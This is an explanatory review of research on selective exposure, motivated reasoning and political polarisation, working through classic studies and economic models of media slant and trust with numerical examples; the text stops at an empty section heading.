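# Motivated reasoning and selective exposure: how people choose information that matches their views, and what that does to polarisation

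## What selective exposure, motivated reasoning and polarisation mean

Selective exposure is the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's current view more often than information that disagrees with it. Research on it goes back to the 1940s and now spans psychology, communication research, political science and economics. A common explanation is motivated reasoning, which means seeking or weighing evidence in a way that depends on the conclusion one wants to reach. The two terms often appear together, but motivated reasoning is only one possible cause of selective exposure, so a person can show selective exposure without it.

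Suppose a voter supports a bill to raise the minimum wage. A news page offers her four headlines about it, two in favour and two against, and she has time to read one article. An outlet's slant is its tendency to report in favour of one side. Outlets that lean towards her view are like-minded sources, and those that lean against it are opposing sources. If she picks a like-minded article today, we learn very little, because she would do so half the time by choosing at random. Selective exposure is a pattern of like-minded choices, either by one voter week after week or by most voters.

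After choosing a headline, our voter judges whether the article makes a good case, and a month later she remembers only some of it. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, called these steps selective exposure, selective perception and selective retention, and thought that together they wrap audiences in "a kind of protective net". This report uses "biased interpretation" for a slanted judgement at the second step, where someone rates the same evidence as stronger when it supports their view. The literature also calls this biased assimilation. People can be biased at one step without being biased at another. Our voter might read both sides every morning but dismiss everything her opponents write, or she might read only her own side and judge it quite fairly. An experiment that gives everyone the same article can show how people interpret it, but not whether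 they would have chosen to read it.

### The 1940 campaign and Festinger's theory

The classic early evidence comes from Erie County, Ohio, during the presidential race between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. *The People's Choice*, a 1940s book cited here in its Greek edition, *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025), reports on a panel of about 600 people interviewed every month for seven months. Among those who stuck with one party from May to election day, about two-thirds saw and heard more campaign material from their own side than from the other, while about one in five saw more from the other side. Exposure was most one-sided among the strongest partisans.

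Their interviews also show that people can take different things from the same message, though these are anecdotes and can't show how often that happens. Willkie's supporters emphasised his rise from poor farm boy to company president. A well-off retired railway supervisor liked him as a businessman. An unemployed musician who had read the same life story concluded that Willkie was on the side of the poor, while a prosperous farming woman was impressed that he now owned four farms worth $88,000.

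Leon Festinger offered a psychological explanation in 1957 with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. As *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) summarises the theory, people who have committed to an attitude or a decision gather supporting information and neglect the rest to escape or avoid that discomfort. If the theory is right, our voter should be choosier about information after she puts a sign for the bill in her front garden than before.

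### Wanting a conclusion and finding reasons for it

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where people want to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where they want to reach a particular conclusion. Later sections call the accuracy goal the accuracy motive. The directional goal that matters most for choosing news is the confirmation motive, which is the wish to have one's present view supported, apart from any gain in accuracy. Hart and colleagues call something very close to this defence motivation. Directional goals are broader than the confirmation motive because people sometimes hope that their present view is wrong, as when a patient who believes that a lump is cancer wants to conclude that it isn't.

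Kunda's most useful claim is that people cannot believe whatever they please. When people want to reach a conclusion, they try to build a case that would satisfy a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if the case seems to hold up. Strong arguments can therefore still force them to accept a conclusion they don't want. The bias comes from how they search their memory. They look for facts and rules that support the answer they want, and don't notice that they would have found different ones if they had looked for support for the opposite answer.

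A biased memory search need not involve much emotion. In one experiment that Kunda describes, people asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than people asked whether they were introverted. Kunda took seriously the possibility that motivation only leads people to ask whether the conclusion they want is true, and that their ordinary habits of testing a hypothesis then bias what they recall. She granted that most of the evidence for a biased memory search was indirect.

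The choice of sources matters because of this limit. If people need reasons before they can believe what they want, a source that supplies ready-made reasons lets them believe more of it. In Erie County, Republicans who felt uneasy about Willkie's links to the utility companies took up the argument that a businessman would run the government better. Democrats who disliked the idea of a third term for Roosevelt told themselves that a world crisis called for an experienced president. Each party's campaign kept supplying such arguments. Kunda's review mostly left out studies of which information people choose to see, so this step from reasoning to selection extends her argument.

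### Preference and surroundings

People can read mostly content they agree with even if they don't prefer it. Suppose the voter's friends share ten articles about the wage bill and eight of them favour it. If she clicks at random, about 80 per cent of what she reads will agree with her. This is de facto exposure, a one-sided mix of information that comes from a person's surroundings rather than from a preference for agreement. Researchers call it curation when friends, an editor or an algorithm select content for a user. An echo chamber is an environment of mostly like-minded content, whether it results from curation, choice or geography.

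The distinction between encountering agreeable information and preferring it once cast serious doubt on the idea of selective exposure. In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed the studies then available and concluded, as Hart and colleagues recount, that people in daily life did meet mostly agreeable information, because that was what was around them. When experimenters let people choose freely, the results went against a preference for agreement as often as they supported it. Later reviews were more favourable to Festinger's view, and Hart and colleagues found a moderate preference for agreement when they pooled the experiments. In the usual laboratory task, half the titles on offer support the participant's view and half oppose it, so any tilt in the choices must come from the participant.

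Lazarsfeld and colleagues saw both causes of selective exposure from the start. Undecided voters whose income, religion and place of residence were typical of Republicans tended to see more Republican material. This was partly because farmers read farm papers, which were mostly Republican, and partly, they thought, because people were readier to notice some things than others. They pointed out that more Democrats than Republicans listened to Roosevelt, even though Republican material was more plentiful in the county as a whole. That is some evidence of choice, but it is weaker than it looks, because a county total does not show what material each person had available. More recent writers also include both causes. Repetto (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, traces consistent and often polarised worldviews to an interplay of de facto and self-initiated processes.

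Even when people really do prefer information that matches their views, they may be either seeking agreement or avoiding disagreement. These are hard to tell apart when someone can read only one article, because choosing one side means leaving out the other. Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online*, therefore let people choose as many articles as they liked. In early 2005 he recruited 727 readers of two American news sites, one left-wing and one right-wing, showed each of them five current news items, and asked which they would like to read. He then asked how much they expected each item to support and to challenge their own opinion, on scales from 2 to 10. Expected support averaged 6.5 for the items they wanted to read and 5.9 for those they passed over. The gap in expected challenge was about half as large (7.1 for the items they wanted and 7.4 for the others), and it was only marginally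 significant once Garrett controlled for other factors. Readers also spent longer on the articles that challenged them more.

So these readers sought out news that agreed with them but did little to avoid news that didn't. Most were strong partisans who already got news from a partisan site, so avoidance should have shown up among them if it were common. But they were volunteers who knew they were being studied, and they may have spent a long time reading only because they were looking for flaws. Still, the distinction matters in practice, because someone who seeks agreement but tolerates disagreement can read mostly one side's news without living in an echo chamber.

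### What polarisation can mean

Metzger and Hartsell (2015) use the term "partisan selective exposure" when the information is political news. They quote a warning from 2010 that like-minded viewpoints make people more polarised and deepen political divides. This familiar warning is hard to test without a definition of "polarised".

Issue polarisation means that opinions on an issue move further apart. Suppose voters rate a minimum wage bill from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour). If half of them rate it 4 and half rate it 6, and a year later the two halves rate it 2 and 8, the electorate has polarised on the issue. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between political camps, which can happen even if they agree on issues such as the minimum wage. Researchers often measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party and taking the difference between the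 ratings.

Sorting is the easiest of these to misread, because party and opinion line up without anyone's opinion having to become more extreme. For example, 50 of 100 voters might rate a wages bill at 3 and the other 50 at 7, with each party drawing equally from both groups, so that each party's average is 5. If voters then switch parties until all the 3s are in one and all the 7s are in the other, the averages become 3 and 7. On a chart, this looks as if voters' opinions have moved apart, although nobody has changed their mind about the bill.

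Totals can also stay almost the same while individuals change. In October 1940, 42 per cent of the Erie County panel members who named a party meant to vote Democratic, and in November 41 per cent of those who voted did so. Anyone who had polled two separate samples would have concluded that nothing had happened. Lazarsfeld and colleagues interviewed the same people both times, so they could see that 13 per cent had not done what they said they would do a few weeks earlier. Researchers who want to show that news choices change opinions therefore need to follow individuals.

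### Belief as a probability

Much of the theory treats a belief as a probability. The prior is the probability that a person gives to a claim before she sees some evidence, and the posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Bayes's rule says how to get from one to the other, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

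$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if the claim is true})}{P(\text{evidence if the claim is false})}$$

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. It measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim.

The voter thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the wage bill will cost jobs in her state, so her prior odds are 1 to 3. She then reads an article reporting that job losses are coming. She thinks the outlet would run such an article with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.4 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Her odds rise to 2 to 3, which is a posterior probability of 40 per cent.

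Now suppose she thinks the outlet is slanted against the bill and would run the article with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.7 if it were false. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.14, and her posterior is just under 28 per cent. The same article now barely changes her belief, and she has made no mistake as long as she is right about the outlet.

A neighbour of hers opposes the bill and puts the probability of the claim at 75 per cent. If he reads the article and also gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, he rises to about 86 per cent, so both of them have moved up. Two people who give the same evidence the same likelihood ratio always move in the same direction. For one to go up while the other goes down, they must either read different things (selection) or give the same evidence different likelihood ratios (interpretation).

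### Two questions for the evidence

A voter may choose a like-minded source because she enjoys hearing that she is right. She may also choose it because she believes the opposing outlet prints job-loss stories whatever the facts are, so that reading it would teach her little. The confirmation motive and the accuracy motive can therefore lead her to the same choice. Kunda notes that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as people relying on what they already expected. She thought later work had answered them, but she also reports a study in which people examined an implausible claim, that caffeine may be good for one's health, about as critically as they examined threatening evidence. Surprise alone can make a person hard to convince. The motive matters in practice because proof that an opposing source is accurate might win over readers who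 distrust it, but would do much less to persuade readers who dislike what it tells them.

It is also hard to judge how much people's choice of sources affects their views when those views stay the same. About half of the people in Erie County knew in May how they would vote, and voted that way in November. Klapper estimated that reinforcement there was roughly ten times as common as conversion. These figures could mean that the campaign did almost nothing or, as Lazarsfeld and colleagues concluded, that it did a great deal by giving wavering partisans reasons to stay. Only a comparison with similar people who saw different material could decide between the two readings. Strong views may also lead people to like-minded sources that then make those views stronger, which researchers call a reinforcing spiral. A survey taken on a single day would show strong partisans reading partisan news whether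 the views came first, the news came first, or each strengthened the other.

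## Models in which people enjoy agreement

Economists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome, and assume that she picks the outcome with the highest score. In the standard version, information is worth having only if it leads to a better decision. That makes it hard to explain why our voter, who has plenty of time to read, would turn down a free and accurate article about the wage bill. The models in this section explain her choice by assuming that she enjoys agreement, or enjoys holding a particular belief.

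### Trading accuracy for agreement

The clearest example comes from Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*. A newspaper receives some data, $d$, and adds a slant, $s$, so it reports $n = d + s$. A reader who believes $b$ and pays a price $P$ for the paper gets utility

$$U = \bar u - \chi s^2 - \varphi (n-b)^2 - P$$

Here $\bar u$ is the value a reader gets from reading the news at all, $\chi$ is how much she dislikes slant, and $\varphi$ is how much she dislikes news that is far from her belief. A reader with $\varphi = 0$ wants only the facts.

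Suppose a study estimates that the wage bill will cost 4,000 jobs, while the voter expects it to cost none. Let both weights equal 1 and count jobs in thousands. A straight report has no slant but sits 4 away from her belief, so she loses 16. A report of no job losses matches her belief but needs a slant of 4, so she again loses 16. A report of 2,000 lost jobs costs her 4 for the slant and 4 for the disagreement, a total of 8, and no other report does better. To find the best slant for any weights, differentiate $U$ with respect to $s$ and set the result to zero:

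$$s^* = \frac{\varphi}{\chi+\varphi}(b-d), \qquad n^* = \frac{\varphi\, b + \chi\, d}{\chi+\varphi}$$

The reader's favourite report is a weighted average of the facts and her belief. If she cares equally about agreement and avoiding slant, it lies halfway between them. If she cares three times as much about agreement, it lies three-quarters of the way to her belief, at 1,000 lost jobs.

A newspaper can slant its news without printing anything false, because $n$ stands for the impression a story leaves. Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine that unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes a gloomy economist. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions a rise of just 0.2 points without giving the level, and quotes a cheerful strategist.

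### One newspaper or two

Newspapers in the model first commit to a slanting rule and then set a price. Readers buy a newspaper if the pleasure they get from it, on average, justifies the price. The outcome depends on what readers want and on whether they agree with each other.

| | One newspaper | Two newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers want only the facts | No slant | No slant, lower price |
| Readers share a belief and like to see it confirmed | Slant towards that belief | The same slant, lower price |
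| Readers hold different beliefs and like to see them confirmed | Slant towards the average belief | Slant towards points beyond the most extreme readers |

When all readers share a belief, a second newspaper does not make the news more accurate. Both newspapers compete to supply the slanted news that readers want, which only lowers its price.

The bottom row is the surprising one. Suppose readers' beliefs are spread evenly from 10,000 jobs gained to 10,000 jobs lost, and the study again finds 4,000 lost. With equal weights, a paper reports the halfway point between its target and the facts. A single paper aims at the average belief, which is no change, and reports 2,000 lost jobs (unless beliefs are so far apart that it does better by giving up the readers at both ends). Two papers aim at 15,000 gained and 15,000 lost, one and a half times as far out as their most extreme readers. One gives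 the impression that the bill will create 5,500 jobs, and the other that it will destroy 9,500. Our voter, whose belief is in the middle, got her favourite report from the single paper but now has to choose between two that she likes much less.

Papers slant their news this far because it lets them charge more. If the most extreme readers are at −1 and 1, and slant and disagreement have equal weights, the papers aim at −1.5 and 1.5, each sells to half the readers, and each charges 3. If the left-hand paper moved in to −1, its share would rise to about 54 per cent. But the two papers would be closer substitutes and would compete harder on price, so it could charge only about 2.7, and its revenue per potential reader would fall from 1.50 to 1.47. Mullainathan and Shleifer point out that a single owner of both papers would have no price competition to avoid, and so wouldn't go beyond the most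 extreme readers. They also warn that the slant of the papers is a poor guide to how extreme their readers are.

This result depends on prices, so a website that people read for free lacks this particular reason to be more slanted than its audience. It also requires everyone to value news enough to keep buying a paper. If they don't, the two papers move closer together. More importantly for polarisation, the model holds readers' beliefs fixed, so it can explain why newspapers become more one-sided but can't show that their readers' opinions move apart.

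### The reader who compares both papers

Mullainathan and Shleifer add a "conscientious reader", who reads every paper but is too small a part of the market to affect what the papers print. They treat a news event as a long list of favourable and unfavourable facts, and assume that papers slant by leaving some out. If one paper drops facts that hurt the bill and the other drops facts that help it, the conscientious reader gets the whole list by reading both. If both lean the same way, she learns no more than she would from the less slanted one. She can therefore be better informed when the public is divided than when it is united, even though each paper is more slanted. They conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

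She has to compare the papers' facts, not just their conclusions. In the wage example, averaging the two papers' figures gives 2,000 lost jobs, which is the same as the single paper reported and half the true estimate. The two papers slant in opposite directions, but she gets the whole list of facts only if each paper includes everything the other leaves out. If both leave out some of the same facts, comparing them still helps, but less.

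The conscientious reader, however, isn't typical in this model. The other readers dislike disagreement, so they would pay to avoid the second paper. It is also odd that a reader would need a second paper, since one who knows that her paper always reports the midpoint between the facts and her belief of zero can double its figure to recover the facts. Mullainathan and Shleifer say readers dislike slant partly because working out the truth takes effort. But if readers make that effort, slant wastes their time without misleading them.

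### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

In other models, people enjoy the belief itself. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) argue that people hold some beliefs, such as political ideologies and religious faith, partly because they value them. A belief can give comfort directly, as hope does. It can also be useful, as when people keep working on a long project because they are confident in their abilities. In both cases people trade off accuracy against desirability, usually without noticing.

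Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, turn this trade-off into a formula. In their two-period version, with discounting left out, a person's well-being is

$$W = \tfrac12\,\hat E[u(a)] + \tfrac12\,E[u(a)]$$

The first term is her pleasure from looking forward to the future, calculated with the probabilities she believes. The second is what she will get on average, calculated with the true probabilities. Both depend on $a$, the action she chooses given her beliefs. She can't enjoy the thought of being rich next year while saving as though she will be poor, so a comforting false belief also leads her to make worse decisions.

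Some bias is nearly always worth having in this model. Suppose an investor overstates the chance that her shares will do well by $x$ percentage points, which gives her $10x$ units of comfort but loses her $x^2$ units through worse investments. One point of optimism brings 10 units of comfort and a loss of 1 unit. The loss is small at first because her original plan was the best one available, and slightly different plans are almost as good. Comfort exceeds the loss by the most when the bias is 5 points. If mistakes did only a fifth as much harm, the best bias would be 25 points.

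People don't consciously choose their biases in this account. Brunnermeier and Parker think of the process as hard-wired, and their agents don't know that their beliefs might be wrong. They also put some limits on belief, so nobody can expect to win a lottery without a ticket. Within those limits, the harm from bad decisions restrains bias. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* describes the extreme case without any such restraint, in which an agent who values optimism believes that luck will do everything for him and makes no effort.

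In the model, identical people can split into camps. In one example, everyone has the same tastes and information, and a risky asset does well with probability 0.75. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of people put the probability at 0.82 and buy the asset, while 22 per cent put it at 0.38 and bet against it, so nobody has the probability right. Each belief is comfortable for someone who has bet that way, and both groups have the same overall well-being.

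Brunnermeier and Parker write about investing and saving, but their rule that biases are larger where mistakes do less harm also applies to politics. Suppose our voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether the wage bill passes, and a bad bill would cost her $2,000. A mistaken belief that changes her vote then has an expected cost of a fifth of a cent. A café owner who relies on the same belief when deciding how many people to hire could lose the full $2,000. The voter can therefore believe what she likes about the bill at almost no expected cost to herself, but if millions of voters do the same, a bad bill may pass and cost them all money.

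But low stakes also remove most of the practical reason to read about the bill, so a voter who cared only about her own decisions might read nothing. To explain why voters read like-minded news, the model has to assume that they get some pleasure from it.

### Choosing not to know

If a belief is pleasant, people have a reason to avoid evidence that threatens it. *Information Avoidance*, a review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), counts someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it exists and would decline it even if it were free. In one experiment it describes, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 rather than learn whether they had one type of herpes virus, and 16 per cent did so for the type most of them considered more serious.

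Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder, is a serious example of the trade-off. Many people at risk decline the genetic test. According to the research that Golman and colleagues review, those who haven't been tested make life decisions much like people who know they don't carry the disease. They keep their hope, but they may decide whether to have children based on a belief that the test would have disproved.

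Someone who enjoys a belief may still want to test it, depending on how her pleasure rises with the probability she gives to it. Our voter thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the wage bill won't cost jobs. Suppose she can find out for certain. If her pleasure equals the probability she gives to the good news, she gets 0.75 by not looking. By looking she gets 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, which also averages 0.75, so she doesn't care either way. If her pleasure is the square root of the probability, not looking gives her 0.87 and looking still gives 0.75 on average, so she avoids the answer. If it is the square of the probability, not looking gives her only 0.56, so she wants to know. How her pleasure varies with the probability is hard to observe.

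Golman and colleagues see a problem with theories in which disappointment hurts more than a pleasant surprise pleases. These theories predict that people will avoid information in almost every situation, yet people in one experiment paid for information that couldn't affect their decision, apparently out of curiosity. Golman and colleagues therefore set out several other motives, two of which fit politics better. People may dislike information that conflicts with what they already think, as in Festinger's theory. They may also have invested in a belief, as a churchgoer puts time and money into a faith, and not want to hear that this was a mistake. A party activist would then have more reason to avoid opposing news than a voter who agrees with her but has never campaigned.

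### How a motive can change the explanation

Avoiding an article is one way to protect a belief. Two recent models describe what can happen after someone has read it. In Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, a person picks the new belief that gives the best total of comfort and fit with the evidence, minus a cost for moving away from the old belief. They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If comfort rises in proportion to the probability of the pleasant claim, the solution is a modified form of Bayes's rule:

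$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\alpha/\lambda} \times e^{c/\lambda}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on fitting the evidence, $\lambda$ is the penalty for changing one's mind, and $c$ is the comfort of being certain that the claim is true, which is negative if the claim is unwelcome. With $\alpha = \lambda = 1$ and $c = 0$, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

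The article with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised the voter's belief in job losses from 25 to 40 per cent and her neighbour's from 75 to 86 per cent. If job losses are unwelcome to her ($c = -1$) and welcome to him ($c = 1$), her belief instead falls to 20 per cent and his rises to 94 per cent. They move in opposite directions because each has in effect applied a different likelihood ratio. The model thus produces biased interpretation from a motive, but it does so too easily. Even an article with no evidence in it would lower the voter's belief from 25 to 11 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Kunda's point that people need reasons before they can believe what they want.

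The model also separates liking a conclusion from being reluctant to change one's mind, which people often confuse. In one simulation, an agent chooses between evidence that would move it a long way towards the belief it wants and evidence that would move it slightly away from that belief. It picks the supporting evidence when the penalty for changing its mind is small, but switches to the opposing evidence once the penalty passes a certain level. Reluctance to change one's mind can therefore reduce selective exposure. These results come from simulated agents, and Hyland and Albarracin leave tests on people to future work.

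Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, studies people who have rival explanations for the same evidence. In the experiment, a computer secretly picks urn X or urn Y, and a coin toss decides whether the urn comes from cart A or cart B. The participant sees one ball from the urn and states how likely it is that the computer picked X. The carts play the part of the explanations. In one of the problems, X and Y are equally likely to begin with, and the urns contain these shares of purple balls:

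| | Urn X | Urn Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cart A | 70% | 25% |
| Cart B | 35% | 85% |

Suppose the ball is purple. The probability of X is 74 per cent if the ball came from cart A and 29 per cent if it came from cart B. Cart B fits better because its urns produce more purple balls overall. A Bayesian weighs both carts and answers 49 per cent, while someone who adopts only the best-fitting explanation answers 29 per cent.

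Suppose the participant now earns more if the urn is X. Qiao models this motive as extra weight on X, both when the participant judges how well each cart fits and when she works out what the ball means. If she gives X 1.70 times its proper weight, the person who adopts one explanation still chooses cart B and answers 41 per cent. At 1.72 times, cart A seems to fit better, and her answer jumps to 83 per cent. The Bayesian's answer stays at about 62 per cent. A slightly stronger wish can therefore make someone switch from one explanation to another, while a person who keeps both in mind changes her answer gradually.

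Qiao tested this with 193 students, who each did 27 tasks with equal pay for both urns and 27 with about 13 cents extra for X. Based on the equal-pay answers, Qiao classified 132 students as Bayesian, 33 as adopting the best-fitting cart, and 28 as sticking with the initial probability. The extra pay raised the stated probability of X by 8.4 percentage points in the best-fit group and by 0.5 points among the Bayesians, too little to distinguish from zero. If switching between carts explains this, the effect in the best-fit group should be larger when the two carts fit almost equally well. The estimates were in that direction but weren't statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that motives have more effect on people who settle on a single explanation, but weaker evidence about why. The students also had no earlier opinion to defend and no choice of what to read.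 They wanted X to be true, but the experiment didn't test whether people want to hear that they had been right.

### Pinning down the taste for agreement

A taste for agreement can fit almost any pattern of choice when the ratio $\varphi/(\chi+\varphi)$ can differ for every reader and every issue. If a reader picks a report 30 per cent of the way from the facts to her belief, her ratio is 0.3. If she reads the plain facts, it is zero, meaning she has no taste for agreement. If she seeks out her opponents, one can add curiosity to the model, so no choice counts against the theory.

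The taste $\varphi$ in Mullainathan and Shleifer's formula also covers more than enjoyment. To justify it, they cite research showing that people like stories that match their beliefs and find them more credible. A voter who distrusts the opposing paper and a voter who hates reading it could therefore have the same $\varphi$. The model's predictions about markets are more specific, since a second newspaper should increase slant where readers disagree and leave it unchanged where they agree. But we can't tell readers' motives from slant alone, because readers who want the truth and trust like-minded papers more can also support slanted papers.

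A better test is to reward people for correct answers. *Beliefs and Misbeliefs* (Bénabou, 2021) describes motivated beliefs as resistant to evidence but responsive to what people stand to gain or lose. If our voter knows the opposing paper is accurate but avoids it for comfort, a large enough reward should get her to read it. The reward gives her no reason to switch if she thinks the paper is unreliable. Experimenters can also change people's beliefs about a source's accuracy and see whether their choices change, as a later section discusses.

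Some of the most direct evidence of enjoyment comes from situations where people have nothing left to learn. Golman and colleagues describe a study of investors who logged in to their retirement accounts more than once over a weekend. They made these repeat visits more often when the market had gone up, and the pattern was stronger than for weekday visits. A wish for accuracy can't explain this, because markets were closed and the second visit showed the same figures as the first. But the pleasure of seeing one's own money grow may be much stronger than the pleasure of reading that one is right about the minimum wage.

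## Models in which people want the truth and still pick like-minded sources

Even if our voter gets no pleasure from agreement and reads only to vote correctly on the wage bill, she may still choose the newspaper that leans her way. In *The value of biased information*, Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision maker should sometimes practise selective exposure, even when biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice and has no value beyond informing the decision.

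### A warning from a friend

Calvert's argument rests on advice being imperfect, and the clearest case is advice that is coarse. An editorial or an adviser boils a lot of evidence down to "support" or "oppose". Suppose a study will grade the wage bill's effects, with these chances:

| Grade | If the bill helps | If the bill harms |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | 10% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Bad | 10% | 60% |

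A voter is 80 per cent sure that a bill helps. She has no time to read a study that grades the bill, but she can ask one of two advisers who have read it. The friendly adviser likes the bill and opposes it only if the grade is bad. The hostile adviser dislikes the bill and supports it only if the grade is good. She knows both rules, and neither adviser lies.

If the hostile adviser says "oppose", her belief falls from 80 to 64 per cent, and if he says "support", it rises to 96 per cent. She votes for the bill either way, so asking him doesn't help her. But if the friendly adviser says "oppose", her belief falls to 40 per cent and she changes her vote. Asking the friendly adviser raises her chance of voting correctly from 80 to 84 per cent. Reading the whole study would do no better, because only a bad grade would change her vote.

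*The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) describes this in terms of thresholds. Someone inclined towards one action learns little from an adviser with a low threshold for recommending the other. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's idea to foreign policy, where a leader should take notice if an adviser known to favour a policy warns against it.

In our example, the hostile adviser is useless to anyone more than 69 per cent sure that the bill helps. Above 86 per cent, even the friendly adviser's warning can't change the vote. Between 50 and 69 per cent, both advisers are useful, but the friendly one is more useful.

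This kind of choice can move people's views further apart. The voter's neighbour is only 20 per cent sure that the bill helps, so by the same reasoning he asks the adviser who is hostile to it. If the study comes back mixed, her adviser says "support" and her confidence that the bill helps rises to 90 per cent, while his adviser says "oppose" and his confidence falls to 10. Had they read the study themselves, neither would have become more or less sure, since a mixed grade is equally likely whether the bill helps or harms. At 90 per cent, another report of the same kind can't change her vote, so she won't spend time on one. Suen concludes that a short-run bias can become permanent this way when information takes time or money to get.

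Coarse reporting matters because a summary has to leave something out. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, separate distortion, where an outlet misreports or hides what it knows, from filtering, where it has to select or summarise. Distortion can't help a reader who wants the truth. With filtering, the best source depends on the reader's beliefs and the decision she faces, so a newspaper that endorses each party equally often isn't necessarily the best.

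Hu, Li and Segal (2021), in *The Politics of Personalized News Aggregation*, find a similar pattern when a company designs the news for each reader and reading takes effort. Partisans are mostly advised to vote for their own party, but on rare occasions they get a very strong recommendation to switch. Hu and colleagues cite Chiang and Knight, who found that newspaper endorsements sway readers most when they go against the paper's usual leaning. Readers therefore seem to discount advice they expect, as the argument requires, though this finding doesn't explain why they chose the paper.

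### Trusting a source that sounds right

Our voter knew what her advisers' recommendations meant, but with an unfamiliar newspaper she also has to judge whether it is any good. Often she can only compare its stories with what she already believes. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) model this problem in *Media Bias and Reputation*.

Suppose she is 75 per cent sure that the wage bill won't cost jobs. She thinks a new paper is equally likely to be excellent, which means always right, or ordinary, which means right four times out of five. By her reckoning, an excellent paper would report "no job losses" with probability 0.75. An ordinary one would do so with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the paper does report no job losses, then

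$$P(\text{excellent}\mid\text{no losses}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.75}{0.5\times 0.75+0.5\times 0.65}\approx 0.54$$

If the paper reports job losses instead, the reader's probability that it is excellent falls to 42 per cent. Her neighbour is 75 per cent sure that the bill will cost jobs, so he draws the opposite conclusions from the same stories. One story makes little difference, but ten agreeable stories on unrelated issues, each as likely in her view as the agreeable one about the bill, would make her 81 per cent sure that the paper is excellent. Ten unwelcome ones would leave her 3 per cent sure.

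Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely is right to trust the newspaper less.

Newspapers that care about their reputation then have a reason to slant the news. If readers never find out the truth, an ordinary paper in our example misreports 29 per cent of its findings of job losses, so it reports "no losses" 75 per cent of the time, the same rate as an excellent paper. This slant leaves readers worse informed, even though they want only accuracy. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, by contrast, papers slant because readers enjoy agreement.

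The two models also differ on the effect of competition. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a rival can expose a false story. Competition can therefore reduce slant, and so can anything else that quickly reveals who was right. They report that local sports columnists don't unduly favour the home team in their forecasts, and that television coverage of Bush and Gore before the 2000 election was more balanced in more competitive markets. These comparisons fit their model, but competitive markets may differ from others in many ways.

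They also cite a survey in which nearly 30 per cent of conservatives, but fewer than 15 per cent of liberals, said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20 per cent of conservatives and over 35 per cent of liberals. A Bayesian account predicts this gap, but so does motivated reasoning, since people may disparage a source because they dislike what it reports.

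### How a small bias becomes a large gap in trust

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show why such differences in trust may persist even as readers see more news. In their model, a reader forms her own impression of each issue, from experience or from thinking it through, and compares it with what a source reports. Over many issues she learns how closely the two agree. She knows that her impressions are rough but is certain, perhaps wrongly, that they don't lean to either side.

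Let $a$ be the accuracy of her own impressions, measured by their correlation with the truth, and let $b$ be their bias, measured by their correlation with the conservative position. The source's accuracy and bias are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In the long run, the accuracy she attributes to the source is

$$\text{trust} = \alpha + \frac{b\,\beta}{a}$$

A slightly conservative reader with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ gives a neutral source with accuracy 0.6 a trust of 0.6, which is correct. A right-leaning source has an accuracy of only 0.3 and a bias of 0.7, but she gives it a trust of 0.3 + (0.1 × 0.7)/0.2 = 0.65. She therefore prefers it to the neutral source, which is twice as accurate. A liberal reader with $b = -0.1$ gives the right-leaning source a trust of −0.05 and prefers its left-leaning equivalent.

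The bias grows because the formula divides by $a$. Her impressions are so rough that even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.2 with them. The right-leaning source's correlation of 0.13 looks high by comparison, although more than half of it comes from shared bias. If her impressions were better, with $a = 0.5$, her trust in that source would fall to 0.44 and she would choose the neutral one.

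If she also knows where the parties stand on each issue, she comes to believe the conservative position is usually closer to the truth. The neutral source then seems clearly biased to the left, and with the numbers above she would estimate its bias at −0.35. Showing her a wider range of sources may not help. Gentzkow and colleagues find that disagreement can be about as large when everyone sees every source, because readers discount the ones they distrust.

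The model does not specify where the original bias comes from, which could be upbringing, what is easy to remember, or motivated reasoning. If it is motivated reasoning, a person's wishes might shape her impressions even though she is honestly trying to choose the most accurate newspaper. A reward for correct answers would then not change her choice.

*Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Richard Suen, 2025) shows that, even without biased impressions, Bayesians can form polarised opinions from the same public reports if they are unsure how biased the reports are and disagree about it. Richard Suen is not the Suen of the adviser model.

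### Two outlets and limited time
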